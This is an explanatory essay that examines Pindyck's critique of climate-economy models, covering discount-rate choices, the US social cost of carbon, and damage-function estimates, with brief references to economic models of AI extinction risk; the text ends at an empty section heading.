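# Pindyck's critique of climate-economy models and what it implies for models of AI extinction risk

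## How climate-economy models produce a price for carbon

An integrated assessment model (IAM) combines descriptions of the climate and the economy to value the effects of emissions. Its best-known output is the social cost of carbon (SCC), which is the damage in dollars, discounted to the present, from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. Governments use the SCC to judge how much it is worth spending to cut emissions. In *Climate Change Policy*, the economist Robert Pindyck (2013) asked what these models tell us and answered "Very little." He argued that modelers choose the key inputs freely and that those choices largely determine the result. Modelers disagreed. Pindyck's question also applies to models of AI extinction risk. In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) asks under what conditions society should continue rapid progress in artificial intelligence, given that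 it may speed up economic growth and may also lead to human extinction.

### From a ton of carbon dioxide to a loss of output

IAMs grew out of the energy models of the 1970s. William Nordhaus (2017), in *Integrated Assessment Models of Climate Change*, recalls that the first climate versions were basically energy models with an emissions model attached, and that modelers later added a carbon cycle and a small climate model. Dozens of IAMs now exist, and the largest may have half a million variables. Nordhaus's own, the Dynamic Integrated Climate-Economy model (DICE), is the best known and one of the smallest, with 12 behavioral equations and about 240 lines of code. It can simulate a thousand years in five seconds. DICE is based on the theory of economic growth, in which a society that builds a factory gives up some consumption now for more consumption later. It treats the climate as another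 kind of capital, so cutting emissions is also an investment that reduces consumption today and prevents losses in the future.

Pindyck identifies six elements in most economic analyses of climate policy: emissions, concentrations, temperature, economic impact, the cost of abatement, and social welfare. A modeler may calculate any of them inside the model or supply it from outside. Following one extra ton of carbon dioxide through these elements shows how they fit together.

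The modeler starts by projecting emissions over a century or more. This requires forecasts of GDP and carbon intensity, the amount of carbon dioxide released per dollar of GDP. A "business as usual" projection assumes no new climate policy, and other projections assume some abatement. The modeler adds the extra ton of emissions to the chosen projection.

Next, equations for the carbon cycle turn emissions into concentrations. DICE divides the world's carbon among three boxes: the atmosphere, the shallow ocean together with life on land, and the deep ocean. In the 2010 version, 12 percent of the carbon in the atmosphere moves to the shallow ocean each decade, while 4.7 percent of the carbon in the shallow ocean returns to the atmosphere and 0.5 percent sinks to the deep ocean. The extra ton therefore leaves the air slowly. *Estimating the Social Cost of Carbon for Use in U.S. Federal Rulemakings*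 (Greenstone, Kopits and Wolverton, 2011) puts the half-life of carbon dioxide at roughly 100 years, so the damage from a single ton stretches over many decades.

The link from concentrations to temperature depends mainly on climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. According to Pindyck, the climate takes about 50 years to reach its new equilibrium. One ton causes too little warming to measure, but a model can still compute the year-by-year difference between a world with that ton and a world without it.

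A damage function then turns the rise in temperature into a loss of output. The loss covers farming, flooded coasts and energy use, and also things without a market price, such as health and ecosystems, to which the modeler assigns a dollar value. Pindyck calls this the most speculative element of the six. It is also where DICE differs most from the two other models that matter for the US figures:

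- In DICE, damage rises roughly with the square of temperature and falls on the world economy as a whole. Because a loss of output also reduces investment, damage in one year makes the economy smaller in later years. With the 2007 version's default settings, this raises the SCC by about a quarter.
- Chris Hope developed PAGE (Policy Analysis of the Greenhouse Effect) in 1991 for European decision-makers. It covers eight regions and separates economic, non-economic and catastrophic damage. The power to which it raises temperature is uncertain, anywhere from 1 to 3.
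- Richard Tol developed FUND (Climate Framework for Uncertainty, Negotiation and Distribution) in the early 1990s, originally to study international capital transfers in climate policy. It has separate damage equations for eight sectors in sixteen regions. In some sectors the speed of warming matters as well as its level, and the model has no catastrophic damage.

A modeler needs the cost of abatement to work out how far to cut emissions, but it plays no direct part in the damage from the extra ton. In a model of this type, the best policy is to cut emissions until avoiding the next ton costs as much as the damage that ton would do. Nordhaus notes that the SCC then equals the carbon tax, provided the economy has no other distortions.

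### The welfare function and the discount rate

What the modeler has by now is a long series of small losses, one for each year. Turning the series into a single figure requires a judgment about how much a loss in 2100 or 2200 matters today. Most models rely on the same simple welfare function for this:

W = E₀ ∫₀^∞ [Cₜ^(1−η) / (1−η)] e^(−ρt) dt

Here W is social welfare, Cₜ is consumption at time t, and E₀ is an expectation formed today, needed because future consumption is uncertain. Most IAMs, however, use a single fixed path for the future. Modelers who want to include uncertainty usually use Monte Carlo simulation, running the model many times with inputs drawn at random from assumed probability distributions.

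The rate of time preference, ρ, is the rate at which welfare counts for less merely because it comes later. If ρ is zero, the welfare of people living a century from now counts as much as ours. If ρ is 1 percent a year, it counts about 37 percent as much.

The curvature of utility, η, measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people grow richer. An extra dollar is worth the same to everyone if η is 0, while an extra one percent of income is worth the same to everyone if η is 1, so that a dollar is worth less to the rich. In Pindyck's example, a future generation consumes twice as much as we do, and an extra unit of consumption is worth 1/2^η as much to them as to us, which is half as much when η is 1 and a quarter as much when η is 2. η also measures risk aversion, because a person for whom extra consumption quickly loses value will dislike a gamble between having much and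 having little. Economists call this function "constant relative risk aversion" utility because η is the same at every level of income.

The discount rate follows from these two parameters and the growth rate of consumption per person, g. According to the formula, one more unit of consumption at time t adds Cₜ^(−η) e^(−ρt) to welfare. If consumption grows steadily at rate g, that quantity shrinks each year at the rate

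R = ρ + ηg

which is the yearly rate at which the model marks down future consumption. Growth enters because it makes our descendants richer, so that a dollar lost means less to them. With ρ at 1 percent, η at 2 and g at 2 percent, R is 5 percent, and $100 of damage a century from now is worth about 76 cents today. At a rate of 3 percent the same damage is worth about $5.20. This sensitivity is one reason why Nordhaus and the British economist Nicholas Stern arrived at carbon costs about ten times apart.

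The climate and AI literatures use symbols differently. Pindyck uses δ for the rate of time preference, while Jones uses it for the extinction hazard, the yearly probability that using advanced AI ends humanity. Jones also uses γ for the curvature of utility. From here on, ρ means time preference, η means the curvature of utility, and δ means the extinction hazard.

### How the US government arrived at $21

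Executive Order 12866 requires US agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of their regulations, but for a long time agencies gave cuts in carbon dioxide no dollar value. *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Metcalf and Stock, 2017) describes how this changed. In 2006 the agency responsible for fuel-economy standards left the benefit of these cuts out of its analysis, saying that published estimates varied too widely. A federal appeals court sent the rule back in 2008, holding that the value was "certainly not zero." Agencies then began to choose their own values. The fuel-economy agency used $7 a ton in May 2008, and by October it was recommending $2 for damage to the United States alone and $33 for damage to the world.

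In 2009 the White House convened an Interagency Working Group to agree on common figures. The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon's *Technical Support Document* (2010) explains the procedure. The group took DICE, PAGE and FUND and gave all three the same inputs on three points:

- For climate sensitivity it used a probability distribution with a median of 3°C, a two-thirds chance of a value between 2°C and 4.5°C, and no chance of a value above 10°C.
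- For population, GDP and emissions it used five scenarios from a Stanford modeling exercise. Four of them describe business as usual, and the fifth describes a world that stabilizes greenhouse gases at a fairly low level.
- For discounting it used constant rates of 2.5, 3 and 5 percent in place of a welfare function, so ρ and η do not appear in the calculation at all.

The group kept the developers' choices for everything else, including the damage functions. It recognized that these functions were incomplete and highly uncertain, but could not find a better way to put a dollar value on the damage from warming without starting its own research program. It also counted damage to the whole world, because emissions from the United States do harm everywhere.

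Greenstone and colleagues, who took part in the work, describe the computation in four steps. First, the analyst runs a model on a baseline scenario and records temperature and consumption in each year. Second, the analyst adds a unit of carbon in the chosen year and runs the model again. Third, the analyst calculates the damage in each year as the difference in consumption between the two runs. Finally, the analyst discounts those damages back to the year of the emission, adds them up, and divides by the size of the added unit to get dollars per ton. All the runs extend to 2300.

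The group repeated this 10,000 times for each pairing of a model with a scenario, drawing a new value of climate sensitivity each time. With three models and five scenarios, this produced 150,000 runs for each discount rate, which the group pooled with equal weight. At a 3 percent discount rate, the median was $14 a ton and the average was $21, with 5 percent of the runs below −$9 and 5 percent above $65. The $21 became the central official value for a ton emitted in 2010, in 2007 dollars. The group also told agencies to consider $5 and $35, the averages at the two other discount rates, and the $65 from the upper tail.

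Averaging the published results over the five scenarios shows what each model contributed:

| Average SCC for 2010, in 2007 dollars | 5 percent | 3 percent | 2.5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | 9.0 | 28.3 | 42.2 |
| PAGE | 6.5 | 29.9 | 49.4 |
| FUND | −1.4 | 6.0 | 13.6 |
| All three | 4.7 | 21.4 | 35.1 |

At the central discount rate, two of the models give an average cost of a little under $30 and the third, FUND, gives $6, so none is close to $21. FUND's figures are low, and negative at 5 percent, largely because warming of up to about 3°C is beneficial on its default assumptions: carbon dioxide fertilizes crops, some regions gain from milder temperatures, and people adapt when change comes slowly. The official number therefore depends partly on the decision to weight the models equally. The five scenarios are also weighted equally, which Greenstone and colleagues point out amounts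 to giving each a probability of 0.2. The group had considered assigning probabilities formally but found too little information to do so rigorously. Metcalf and Stock warn against reading the scenarios as a model of uncertainty, since they reflect different modelers' central guesses. The 150,000 runs thus explore uncertainty about climate sensitivity quite thoroughly, but they explore most other uncertainties much less.

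In May 2013 the group repeated the exercise with newer versions of the three models, and the central value for 2010 rose to the $33 that Pindyck quotes. Minor technical corrections that November lowered the 2010 value to $32 and the 2015 value from $38 to $37, according to the White House's *Refining Estimates of the Social Cost of Carbon* (2013). The discount rates, the scenarios and the distribution for climate sensitivity stayed the same, according to the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon's *Technical Support Document* (2013). The increase of about half came entirely from changes the developers had made to their models, such as explicit damage from rising seas in DICE and PAGE and less optimistic assumptions about adaptation in PAGE.

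Differences of this size can decide whether a regulation passes a cost-benefit test. Greenstone and colleagues give the example of the fuel-efficiency and emission standards for cars of model years 2012 to 2016. The technology would cost about $346 billion. Leaving aside what drivers save on fuel, the benefits other than lower carbon dioxide emissions came to about $278 billion, so the rule would have failed by $68 billion. Valuing the emission reductions at the central SCC added $177 billion, for a net gain of $108 billion.

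### Pindyck's position

Pindyck is a professor of economics and finance at MIT's Sloan School of Management and, according to his MIT biography, a past president of the Association of Environmental and Resource Economists. Much of his research concerns rare disasters, including nuclear terrorism and catastrophic warming. He is not a climate change skeptic. In his 2013 paper, he compares cutting emissions to buying insurance against an unlikely catastrophe and rejects the idea that society should wait until it knows more. He also cites articles, including one of his own, that make a case for a carbon tax at roughly the official $21 or $33, which the government could adjust later. He credits Nordhaus's early model with helping economists understand the basic mechanisms.

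Pindyck objects to using IAMs as a source of numbers for policy because he thinks their precision is illusory. He makes four charges. Economists cannot establish the correct values of ρ and η, and the SCC changes enormously with the values a modeler picks. Climate sensitivity depends on feedbacks whose strength is largely unknown and perhaps unknowable, so the distributions that modelers use probably understate the uncertainty. The damage functions have no foundation in theory or data and are meaningless for warming of 5°C or more. The models provide no information about the chance or severity of a catastrophic outcome, which Pindyck considers the most important driver of the SCC.

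## The discount rate as a choice, not a finding

Pindyck's first charge is about the discount rate, R. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The SCC depends heavily on R.
2. R depends on ρ and η, together with the growth rate g.
3. Neither evidence nor economic theory fixes ρ and η.
4. A model that takes ρ and η as inputs therefore cannot fix the SCC.

The first premise is easy to confirm. Metcalf and Stock point out that in the Interagency Working Group's 2016 update, the SCC for 2020 nearly quadruples when the discount rate falls from 5 to 3 percent, and more than quintuples when it falls to 2.5 percent. They also reproduce the National Research Council's 2009 estimates. At a rate of 4.5 percent, the SCC was $1 a ton if warming does relatively little damage and $10 if it does more. At 1.5 percent, the figures were $10 and $100. Lowering the discount rate by three points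 thus raised the SCC tenfold, as did switching from the low damage assumption to the high one.

### Nordhaus and Stern

The best-known dispute over ρ and η is between Nordhaus and Stern, who led a review of the economics of climate change for the British government. Nordhaus concluded in 2008 that emission cuts should be very limited at first, which is consistent with an SCC of $20 or less. Stern had called for immediate and drastic cuts, consistent with an SCC above $200.

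Pindyck traces much of the gap to the discount rate. Nordhaus tried to match market data and set ρ at 1.5 percent and η at 2. Stern cited ethical arguments and set ρ near 0 and η at 1. If consumption per person grows by 2 percent a year, the formula R = ρ + ηg gives:

- Nordhaus: R = 1.5% + 2 × 2% = 5.5%
- Stern: R = 0% + 1 × 2% = 2%

Under continuous discounting, a loss t years from now is worth e^(−Rt) times its size today. A loss of $1 trillion in 100 years is therefore worth about $4 billion at Nordhaus's rate and about $135 billion at Stern's, or 33 times as much. Mixing the two men's assumptions shows where the difference comes from:

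| Value today of losing $1 trillion in 100 years | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0 | $135 billion (R = 2%) | $18 billion (R = 4%) |
| ρ = 1.5% | $30 billion (R = 3.5%) | $4 billion (R = 5.5%) |

Raising ρ alone divides the value by about 4.5, while raising η alone divides it by more than 7. At this growth rate, the choice of η matters more, although the choice of ρ is more obviously an ethical one.

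The two SCC estimates differ by a factor of about ten, much less than 33, partly because a ton of carbon dioxide starts doing damage long before a century has passed. Discounting doesn't explain the whole gap, because Stern and Nordhaus also made different assumptions about warming, damage and the cost of abatement. Pindyck agrees with critics that Stern's assumptions generally fall outside the consensus range.

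### Market returns or ethics

Economists choose a discount rate in two main ways, which *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) calls positive and normative. The positive approach starts from market returns. A dollar that earns 4 percent a year after inflation grows to more than $50 in a century, so a climate policy that returns less than this leaves future people worse off than the investment would have. This assumes that somebody would make the investment and leave the proceeds to the people who suffer the climate damage.

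The normative approach starts from how society ought to weigh the interests of different generations. The economists Arthur Pigou, Frank Ramsey and Roy Harrod held that each generation's well-being should count equally, which makes ρ zero. Stern took a similar position.

Pindyck thinks neither approach settles the value of ρ. Financial and macroeconomic data suggest a ρ of 2 to 5 percent, and anything above 2 percent would make even a very moderate abatement policy hard to justify. But these data reflect the behavior of investors and consumers, and it is unclear why their preferences should govern effects more than 50 years away, which fall largely on other people. On the ethics, Pindyck argues that economists have personal views but little professional insight. He imagines John and Jane, who have the same income. John saves a tenth of his for the education of his future grandchildren, while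 Jane spends all of hers on things like sports cars and expensive wine. Many people would call John more ethical, but they could not derive that judgment from economic principles.

Pindyck concludes that ρ is a "policy parameter", meaning that it reflects the choices of policy makers, who may or may not care whether voters agree. It could even be negative, for instance if policy makers believed that human character was improving and that their great-grandchildren deserved more weight than they did.

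The same difficulty arises with η. Estimates from macroeconomics and finance range from about 1.5 to at least 4. If η instead expresses how much society dislikes inequality between generations, Pindyck considers about 1 to 3 reasonable. At 2 percent growth, raising η from 1 to 3 adds four percentage points to R.

### Why a higher η usually lowers the SCC

A higher η, meaning greater risk aversion, has two opposing effects on how much a society would pay to prevent climate damage. It gives less weight to losses in a richer future. When future consumption is uncertain, it also gives more weight to outcomes in which people turn out poor, which makes protecting them more valuable.

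An extended version of the discounting formula, which Drupp and colleagues set out, contains both effects:

R = ρ + ηg − ½η(η + 1)σ²

Here g is average consumption growth, and σ measures how much growth varies from year to year. The formula assumes that each year's growth is independent of the others and normally distributed. With η at 2, g at 2 percent and σ at 3.6 percent, a value from the discounting literature, the growth term adds 4 points to R and the uncertainty term subtracts only about 0.4. With η at 4, the growth term adds 8 points and the uncertainty term subtracts only about 1.3.

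According to Pindyck, most models show that a higher η reduces the benefits of abatement unless risk aversion is extreme, with η above about 4. This result assumes that growth varies only modestly. A chance of severe and lasting economic decline strengthens the uncertainty effect, which favors abatement, and without growth the opposing effect disappears. The result is awkward for anyone who chooses η on ethical grounds, because a strong dislike of inequality normally favors the poor, and people alive today are poorer than future generations as long as growth continues.

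### How far surveys and markets narrow the range

The third premise is the most open to challenge. Pindyck writes that what counts as a reasonable input is "very much in the eye of the modeler". If there were no limit to this, people who study discounting should favor rates scattered across the whole possible range.

Drupp and colleagues tested this in 2014. They asked 627 potential experts, who had published on discounting in leading economics journals since 2000, to recommend a long-term rate for public projects that affect future generations. The question concerned payoffs already adjusted for risk, so the answers are risk-free rates. The analysis uses replies from 197 experts, 185 of whom gave numbers.

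The recommended rates ran from 0 to 10 percent, but the median was 2 percent and 77 percent of the experts found 2 percent acceptable. For 92 percent, the range of acceptable rates overlapped with the interval from 1 to 3 percent. This last figure makes agreement look a little stronger than it is, because an expert who would accept nothing below 3 percent still counts. Stern's central rate of 1.4 percent was acceptable to 58 percent, and Nordhaus's long-term rate of 4.5 percent to 31 percent. (Both rates are lower than those calculated above, which assume growth of 2 percent.)

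The experts agreed less on the components of the rate. The most common value for ρ was zero, but the median was 0.5 percent, the average was 1.1 percent and the highest was 8 percent. Answers for η ranged from 0 to 5, with a median of 1. When Drupp and colleagues put each expert's own ρ, η and growth forecast into R = ρ + ηg, they got an average of about 3.5 percent, whereas the experts recommended 2.3 percent on average. Only 36 experts recommended the rate that the formula gave for their own answers. Many of the others had adjusted for uncertainty or for the growing scarcity of environmental goods, and some doubted that the formula was a suitable guide.

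The survey therefore weakens Pindyck's third premise without overturning it. Experts can roughly agree on R while disagreeing about ρ and η. But even between 1 and 3 percent, the present value of a $1 trillion loss a century from now falls from $368 billion to $50 billion. A survey of opinions also cannot show that an ethical opinion is correct. Drupp and colleagues acknowledge that there is no accepted way to combine such answers, and that the right weighting depends on whether experts disagree about values or about forecasts. Averaging uncertain growth forecasts makes sense, but it is less clear what an average of two moral positions represents.

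Market evidence for such long periods is scarce, since few assets have payoffs that begin a century from now. Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel (2014), in *Very Long-Run Discount Rates*, found one in the housing markets of the United Kingdom and Singapore. Buyers there can purchase either a freehold, which lasts forever, or a leasehold, which often lasts between 99 and 999 years. The difference in price between two otherwise identical homes is what buyers pay today for the use of the home after the lease ends. As a fraction of the freehold price, it equals

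e^(−(r − h)T)

where r is the discount rate, h is the growth rate of rents and T is the number of years left on the lease. Leaseholds with 100 years left sold for 10 to 15 percent less than freeholds. A gap of 12 percent means that r is about 2.1 points higher than h, and with rents growing by about 0.5 percent a year, r is about 2.6 percent. The usual return on housing is far higher. Even at a conservative 6.5 percent, with rents growing by 2 percent, the gap should have been only about 1 percent. Giglio and colleagues concluded that households discount payments more than a century away at less than 2.6 percent, which is above Stern's rate but well below the returns that Nordhaus relied on.

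Later work has cast doubt on this evidence. Bracke (2017), in *The Time Value of Housing*, used historical sales and also found that rates decline with time, but his estimate at 100 years was around 3 percent after subtracting rent growth, compared with about 2.1 percent in the calculation above. Silva and Szumilo (2026), in *Rates of discount past*, repeated the British part of the original study with public records and reproduced the basic link between lease length and price. But the link disappeared when they controlled for the original length of the lease or compared homes within the same building, checks that had made no difference in the original study. The price gap may therefore reflect differences between buildings or contracts, and it would be unwise to base a discount rate on it. Even a reliable estimate would only describe what home buyers do, so someone who sets ρ at zero on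 moral grounds could accept it without changing ρ.

### The rates governments use

Governments still have to choose a discount rate. According to HM Treasury, Britain switched in 2003 from a rate that reflected private returns to one that reflects society's preferences over time. The new rate of 3.5 percent combined a ρ of 0.5 percent, an η of 1, growth of 2 percent and an extra 1 percent for catastrophic risk. It applied to the first 30 years of the period being assessed, then fell to 3 percent, and to 2.5 percent after year 75.

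The Treasury recently commissioned an independent review from two economists who had worked on the 2014 survey. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, Freeman and Groom (2026) kept ρ at 0.5 percent, raised η to 1.25 and lowered growth to 1.5 percent. They subtracted 0.5 percentage points for the possibility of rare economic disasters, which gave 1.875 percent. They warned against taking the formula too literally and compared the result with other evidence, including inflation-linked government bonds, which yielded slightly over 2 percent. They settled on 2 percent, plus 1 percent for the risk of a typical project. For projects that pay off mainly in disasters, such as pandemic preparedness, they recommended 1.5 percent. The University of York (2026) reports that the government lowered its headline rate from 3.5 to 3 percent in autumn 2026 and promised to review it every five years.

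The close match between the formula and the bond market suggests that market and ethical approaches need not be far apart. But the match is recent, and for years before it bond yields differed substantially from the official risk-free rate. Freeman and Groom attribute that gap to special factors such as central banks' bond purchases. The ranges they consider plausible for the formula's inputs also produce risk-free rates from 0 percent, using all the lowest values, to about 3.1 percent, using all the highest.

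The United States has moved in the other direction. Circular A-4, the federal guidance on regulatory analysis, had set discount rates of 3 and 7 percent since 2003. A revision in November 2023 replaced both with 2 percent, falling gradually to 1.1 percent for effects around 2170, according to the National Law Review. *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (2025) finds that most of the nine peer reviewers considered key parts of the new approach to discounting ill-advised.

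The Office of Management and Budget rescinded the revision in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version, as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* recounts. In *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, the office's director, Vought (2025), then revoked the 2023 version of its guidance on federal programs and restored the 1992 version. A $1 trillion loss in 100 years is worth $135 billion today at a discount rate of 2 percent, but $50 billion at the reinstated rate of 3 percent and $0.9 billion at 7 percent. The reversal came with a change of administration, which fits Pindyck's description of the discount rate as a policy parameter.

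### Whether the disagreement is a defect of the models

Before Pindyck, *Limitations of Integrated Assessment Models of Climate Change* (DeCanio, Ackerman and colleagues, 2009) argued that IAMs rely on controversial empirical and philosophical assumptions when they apply relatively high discount rates across generations. Defenders can accept this and still deny that the models are at fault. According to Metcalf and Stock, the modeler John Weyant attributes the uncertainty in IAMs more to gaps in scientific and economic knowledge than to flaws in the models. Defenders can make a similar argument about values. People disagree about what they owe to future generations, and reporting the SCC at several discount rates shows how much the estimate depends on their answer.

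This is a good defense of a model whose users see the whole range. It is a weaker defense of a single central figure such as the $21. Pindyck complains that the Interagency Working Group avoided the problem by choosing a middle-of-the-road 3 percent without taking a stand on whether that was correct. Freeman and Groom would end the practice of testing projects at several discount rates, because they think the Treasury should state one best view of social welfare. They suggest showing the undiscounted benefits over time instead, so that officials can discuss fairness between generations separately.

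Pindyck's argument thus shows that $21 should not be treated as a scientific finding, but it does not show that the model misrepresents the climate or the economy. Giving up IAMs would not remove the need to choose a discount rate, because any method that weighs costs today against damage in a century needs some rate for converting one into the other. However, Pindyck's own alternative, the average SCC, is less sensitive to R, and R cancels out of Jones's basic comparison of AI-driven growth with extinction risk.

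## Damage functions without theory or data

Even if economists agreed on a discount rate, they would still need to know how much damage climate change would cause. Pindyck writes that economists can at least draw on scientific results for climate sensitivity, but that "we know almost nothing" about damage, so modelers have made up both the equations and the numbers in them.

### The equations and the source of their numbers

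Most IAMs multiply GDP by a factor L(T) that depends on the rise in temperature, T. Without warming, L is 1. If L is 0.98, warming has cost 2 percent of output. The 2008 version of DICE used this form:

L(T) = 1 / (1 + π₁T + π₂T²)

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman suggested another, which allows for greater losses at high temperatures:

L(T) = e^(−βT²)

Pindyck points out that neither equation follows from economic theory, and that no theory exists from which to derive a better one. He finds the more detailed equations in PAGE and FUND equally arbitrary. Tol himself described part of FUND as "ad hoc".

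The modeler must also choose values for π₁ and π₂, or for β. According to Pindyck, modelers usually pick values that reproduce the common view of moderate warming, which is almost no loss at 1°C, a loss of 1 or 2 percent at 2°C, and 2 to 4 percent at 3 or 4°C. Nordhaus supported his choice by citing the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which put the loss from 4°C of warming at 1 to 5 percent of GDP. The IPCC had taken those figures from its own survey of several IAMs, so Pindyck calls the reasoning "a bit circular."

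The 2013 version of DICE had a similar problem. Nordhaus fitted its damage function to estimates from 13 studies, but five were his own earlier work and four more came from the other two leading IAM developers. Agreement among estimates that share authors and sources is weak evidence that they are right, although an estimate can still be correct if its author built on an earlier model.

### Why moderate warming cannot settle the shape of the curve

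Suppose that everyone accepts a loss of 2 percent at 3°C. The loss at 6°C still depends on the equation. Pindyck (2015), in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, imagines a modeler who comes to believe that damage rises faster than DICE assumes and replaces T² with T³. The effect is easy to calculate if π₁ is zero:

- **Squared:** A 2 percent loss at 3°C requires 1/(1 + 9π₂) = 0.98, so π₂ is about 0.00227. At 6°C, L is 1/(1 + 36 × 0.00227), or about 0.925, which is a loss of 7.5 percent.
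- **Cubed:** The same starting point requires 1/(1 + 27π₂) = 0.98, so π₂ is about 0.000756. At 6°C, L is 1/(1 + 216 × 0.000756), or about 0.86, which is a loss of 14 percent.

| Warming | Squared | Cubed | Weitzman's exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1°C | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 2°C | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| 3°C | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 4°C | 3.5% | 4.6% | 3.5% |
| 6°C | 7.5% | 14.0% | 7.8% |

Up to 2°C, the squared and cubed versions differ by at most about 0.3 percent of GDP. Ordinary booms and recessions change GDP by much more than that, so researchers cannot determine which version is right from observations at low warming. Weitzman's exponential hardly differs from the DICE form at these temperatures if both start from the same 2 percent. The power of T matters much more than the choice between a fraction and an exponential.

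*On the physics of three integrated assessment models* (Calel and Stainforth, 2017) also lists the curvature of the damage function, along with the discount rate, among the economic choices that can have very large effects on policy recommendations.

### Whether heat lowers output or slows growth

Both equations also assume that warming reduces the level of output in a given year but not its growth rate, except indirectly through lower investment. If temperatures returned to normal, L would return to 1 and most of the loss would disappear.

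Pindyck would expect warming to affect the growth rate instead. Some damage, such as the destruction of ecosystems, is permanent. A society that spends money on sea walls and air conditioning also has less left for research and new factories.

A reduction in growth compounds over time. Suppose that an economy would grow by 2 percent a year without warming. In one case, warming lowers its output by 2 percent and growth continues as before. In the other, warming cuts annual growth from 2 to 1.9 percent. After 20 years, output is about 2 percent lower in both cases, so it would be hard to tell them apart with two decades of data. The loss in the first case stays at 2 percent, but in the second it grows to 9 percent after 100 years and 18 percent after 200.

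Pindyck cites a 2012 study by Melissa Dell, Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken as evidence that warming affects economic growth. They used 50 years of temperature and rainfall data for 136 countries and found that higher temperatures reduced the growth rate of GDP but not its level.

Later researchers have questioned whether this effect is permanent. Tol (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the total economic impact of climate change*, distinguishes two kinds of study. Some relate growth to the temperature itself, which implies that a permanently warmer country grows more slowly permanently. Others relate growth to the change in temperature, which implies that growth slows while the country is warming and recovers once the temperature settles. Tol argues that the first approach is inconsistent with the climate literature and the second is consistent with it in principle.

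Economists can also measure how long the effect lasts instead of assuming it. Bilal and Känzig (2024), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, credit Nath and colleagues with showing how to do this for the temperatures of individual countries. The resulting estimate is a 2 to 3 percent loss of GDP from a permanent rise of 1°C. That loss is large, but far smaller than a permanent reduction in growth would eventually produce.

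### Combining the published estimates

Much of the newer work on damage functions relies on meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many studies. This work has produced better-documented estimates, but they differ from one another.

The current version of Nordhaus's model is DICE-2023. Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, estimate that 3°C of warming since preindustrial times costs 3.1 percent of world output. They add up three components:

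- A synthesis of published studies contributes 1.6 percent, compared with 1.2 percent in the 2016 version. These studies generally leave out biodiversity loss, ocean acidification, extreme events and social unrest.
- A study of tipping points, which are thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly, contributes 1 percent.
- A "judgmental adjustment" for everything else contributes 0.5 percent.

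The new damage function is almost twice as steep as the 2016 version. About half of the total comes from the synthesis of damage studies, and about a sixth is openly the modelers' own judgment. The function relies less on guesswork than Pindyck described in 2013, and readers can see exactly where guesswork is used.

In 2017, Peter Howard and Thomas Sterner reached much higher figures. They collected 49 estimates of global damage and removed some, including those that merely updated or reused earlier ones. They then fitted a curve to the rest, controlling for what each study covered, such as whether it included non-market effects. Removing the duplicates raised the estimated damage substantially. For 3°C of warming, they found a loss of 7 to 8 percent of GDP, excluding catastrophes, whereas the 2013 version of DICE gave 2.4 percent.

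Howard and Sterner (2025), in *Methodology Matters*, repeated the exercise with a new search of the literature. Excluding catastrophes, they estimate a loss at 3°C of 3.2 percent without growth effects and 9.2 percent with them. Including growth effects therefore adds six percentage points even at moderate warming. Their best estimate, which gives some weight to growth effects and to catastrophes, is 7.1 to 12.6 percent, or two to four times the DICE-2023 figure. They attribute the gap mainly to how the two teams searched for, selected and weighted studies, and to their own decision to control for differences in method.

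In the published version of his meta-analysis, Tol finds that surveys of experts give the most pessimistic estimates and econometric studies the most optimistic. By contrast, Howard and Sterner found in 2017 that some of the newer statistical studies implied steeper damage than older methods. The difference may arise partly because Tol analyzes studies of weather separately from studies of climate, while Howard and Sterner combine them. Tol also reports that his central estimate is now negative at every level of warming, whereas FUND showed benefits from moderate warming.

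These decisions matter in practice because the US Environmental Protection Agency drew on Howard and Sterner's damage function for the social cost estimates it published in 2023 (Howard 2026). Howard adds that meta-analysis has a reputation as the objective way to combine estimates, and asks why the disparities persist. The answer so far is that researchers have to choose which studies to include, and careful researchers choose differently. They can still compare their lists of studies and trace the disagreement to particular choices, which they couldn't do with a curve that a modeler had assumed.

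### Adding up damage sector by sector

A second approach estimates each kind of damage separately. Rennert, Errickson and colleagues (2022), in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, built an IAM called GIVE (Greenhouse Gas Impact Value Estimator). It has a damage function for each of four sectors, based on recent research, and calculates most damages for 184 countries. They ran it 10,000 times with different draws for economic growth, emissions, the climate and damage. At a discount rate of 2 percent, the average SCC was $185 a ton in 2020 dollars, with 5 percent of the runs below $44 and 5 percent above $413.

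Deaths from heat and cold account for $90 of the $185, agriculture for $84, and energy use for about $9. Sea-level rise adds only $2, partly because the model assumes that coastal regions plan ahead and adapt optimally. The estimate for agriculture is particularly uncertain. It is below −$23 in 5 percent of the runs, meaning that farming benefits, and above $263 in another 5 percent.

Rennert and colleagues also show how much of the increase over DICE comes from the damage functions. They started with the 2016 version of DICE and changed one part at a time:

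| Model | Average SCC |
|---|---|
| DICE-2016 | $44 |
| GIVE with the DICE damage function, 3 percent discount rate | $59 |
| GIVE with the four sectoral damage functions, 3 percent discount rate | $80 |
| GIVE with the four sectoral damage functions, 2 percent discount rate | $185 |

The new damage functions raised the SCC by about a third, from $59 to $80. Lowering the discount rate by one point then more than doubled the SCC. Replacing the sectoral functions with either of two global ones from meta-analyses changed the final SCC by between −18 and +11 percent, which implies a range of roughly $150 to $205. In this model, the choice among these published damage functions affects the SCC less than a one-point change in the discount rate does.

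This work answers part of Pindyck's criticism. He acknowledged in 2013 that economists had done considerable research on agriculture and mortality, but complained that the damage functions in IAMs had little or nothing to do with it. GIVE's damage functions are based on this kind of research, but its SCC leaves out damages outside the four sectors.

### Measuring the effect on the whole economy

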